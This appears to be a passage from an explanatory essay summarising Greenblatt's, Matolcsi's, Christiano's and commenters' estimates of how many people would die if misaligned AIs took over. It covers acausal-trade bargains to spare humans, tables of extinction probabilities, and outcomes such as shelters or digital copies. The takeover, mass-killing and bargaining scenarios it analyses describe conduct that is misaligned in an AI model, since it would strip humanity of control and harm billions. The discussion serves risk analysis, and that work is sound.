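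A commenter on the post raises a problem that may be worse. A misaligned AI that won could run simulations of its own youth in which nobody rewards kindness. If misaligned AIs win much more often than people do, they could run many more simulations than people could, and a young AI would conclude that it was probably in one of theirs. The commenter thinks the simulations would then cancel out, and people would get only what their chance of winning could secure in an ordinary negotiation, which might be a billion years or an hour.

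Matolcsi lists further ways the plan could fail. The AI might not take the argument seriously. It might want to do things so horrible that it would be wrong to give it ten planets to do them on. And the reward might not be enough to stop it from killing billions while taking over.

He concludes that the argument is a strong reason not to put the probability of the AI killing literally everyone above 80%. That may be a little too strong, because the AI has to accept a long chain of reasoning at an early stage and then bind itself permanently, which requires it to solve a version of the alignment problem. But the case against the argument is no more certain, and the bargain would be worthwhile for an AI even if there were only a modest chance that it was being watched.

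### Why a slight motive may not be enough

Besides impatience and rivalry, neglect can defeat an AI's slight motive, and one of Greenblatt's commenters suggests how. Saving people would take a long plan with many steps, and at each step the AI might switch to something it cared about more. If it stuck with the plan 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, it would finish only once in about 200 attempts. (The figures are invented, and a well-organised AI would not keep reconsidering like this.)

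A slight motive to spare people would also compete with other motives. An AI with a faint wish to preserve humanity might have an equally faint wish to fill Earth with some other intelligent life, or to make it beautiful, and acting on some of these wishes would mean killing everyone. Or it might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as it cares about people. It would then have to work out how to save whole ecosystems, which could take much longer than moving humans into shelters.

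### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt turns all this into numbers in Redwood Research's notes. Each one assumes that a takeover has happened:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. This gives 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, for a motive that exists and works. He rounds it to 70%.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. That would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%.
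4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
5. The AIs might actively want people dead. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
6. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

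If the three routes to extinction are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22%. Greenblatt's estimate is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die. On average, then, about half of all people die (25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%).

The notes don't explain where the 15% for extinction through expansion comes from. It happens to equal the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, and Greenblatt expects such AIs to kill everyone. If that is the connection, the chance of extinction is

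1 − 0.912*a*,

where *a* is the chance that a slight motive exists. The table uses this reading. It changes the chance that a motive exists and the chance that it fails anyway, and leaves his other guesses alone.

| A slight motive exists | It fails anyway | Extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 22% | 52% |
| 85% | 50% | 22% | 64% |
| 50% | 15% | 54% | 71% |
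| 50% | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| 15% | 15% | 86% | 91% |

The chance of extinction depends almost entirely on whether the AI has any motive to spare people, because the calculation assumes even one too weak to save most people would save some. With the sceptical reader's 15%, Greenblatt's model gives a 91% death rate.

Greenblatt's 85% depends heavily on trade. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75%. If these were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 84%. But the 75% applies only if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the chance of those conditions holding is 50%, the 84% falls to 59%, and the chance of extinction rises to 46%. Greenblatt agrees that the two figures are linked, since both depend on how natural it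 is to be kind, and that would lower the total further.

### Other estimates

Greenblatt became slightly more pessimistic after writing the notes. Other people's estimates range widely, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | What it assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Takeover | 25% chance of extinction, with half of all people killed on average |
| Greenblatt, in a later comment | Takeover | 35% chance that expansion kills more than half of people, and 25% chance of something like extinction |
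| Christiano | Takeover | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* | Takeover | 50% chance that more than 99% die, later lowered to 20% |
| A commenter on Greenblatt's notes | Apparently only that superintelligence exists | 29% chance that everyone or nearly everyone dies or lives in a zoo, 8% chance that between 1% and 99% die, 63% chance that fewer than 1% die |

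The last commenter says this means a takeover would kill about 89% of people, much higher than Greenblatt's 50%. The comment doesn't show the calculation, but the figure fits if none of the 63% involves a takeover. Counting half of humanity as dead in the middle group then gives (0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37, or 89%. If AIs could take over while killing hardly anyone, some of the 63% would belong in the calculation too. Counting 20 percentage points of it as takeovers would lower the result to 58%. So the gap between the two estimates may come largely from a disagreement about whether such a takeover is possible.

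The commenter thinks an AI takeover is unlikely to kill some people but not all, and compares it to airliner accidents. Most of those kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill only some of the passengers. The commenter also expects that people would fight back as soon as they saw the oceans heating up, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to kill them all. Greenblatt gives more weight to human coups, which usually kill only a small part of the population. Other commenters reply that people who seize a country generally want someone left to rule, and an AI wouldn't.

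All these numbers are personal judgements rather than calculations from data, and Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort". He doesn't think people should act differently if they come to believe extinction after a takeover is 10% likely rather than 90%.

### What survival could look like

In the best case, an AI would leave Earth much as it is. Under Matolcsi's bargain, people would go on having children and improving their world for a billion years, and the AI would step in only to stop them from destroying themselves. Greenblatt notes that once the expansion was under way, a patient AI could also give people a whole star, which would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of its resources.

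People might instead live in shelters while industry ruined the planet outside. The AI could improve the shelters as it grew richer, but it would decide how well the people inside lived.

Digital copies are harder to judge, because Greenblatt thinks whether they count as survival depends on the person's consent. If the AI stores a copy and never runs it, he counts that as a death, though he expects an AI with any reason to run the copy to do so, because running it would take so few resources. One commenter asks what consent would mean if the AI had limited people's choices to death, a bare shelter or a far more comfortable digital life. Another suspects that many religious people would rather die than have an AI copy them and trade them to aliens.

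Matolcsi's offer covers some of these outcomes. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, minus some amount for each person killed in the takeover. He would give two if only a small free population survived, and also two for digital copies alone, provided they had experiences like those of living people.

People disagree about whether some bad outcomes count as survival. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires someone's brain to approve of it. The commenter who lowered the 50% to 20% doesn't count it as killing if the AI lets everyone live out a normal lifespan and then lets civilisation end.

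People would have lost control of the future in every one of these cases. They couldn't build their own superintelligence, and they would have no say in what happened to the other galaxies. If the AI changed its mind about the shelters or Earth, they couldn't stop it. Christiano thinks handing over power this way would probably be a mistake even if nobody died, and that it could never be undone.
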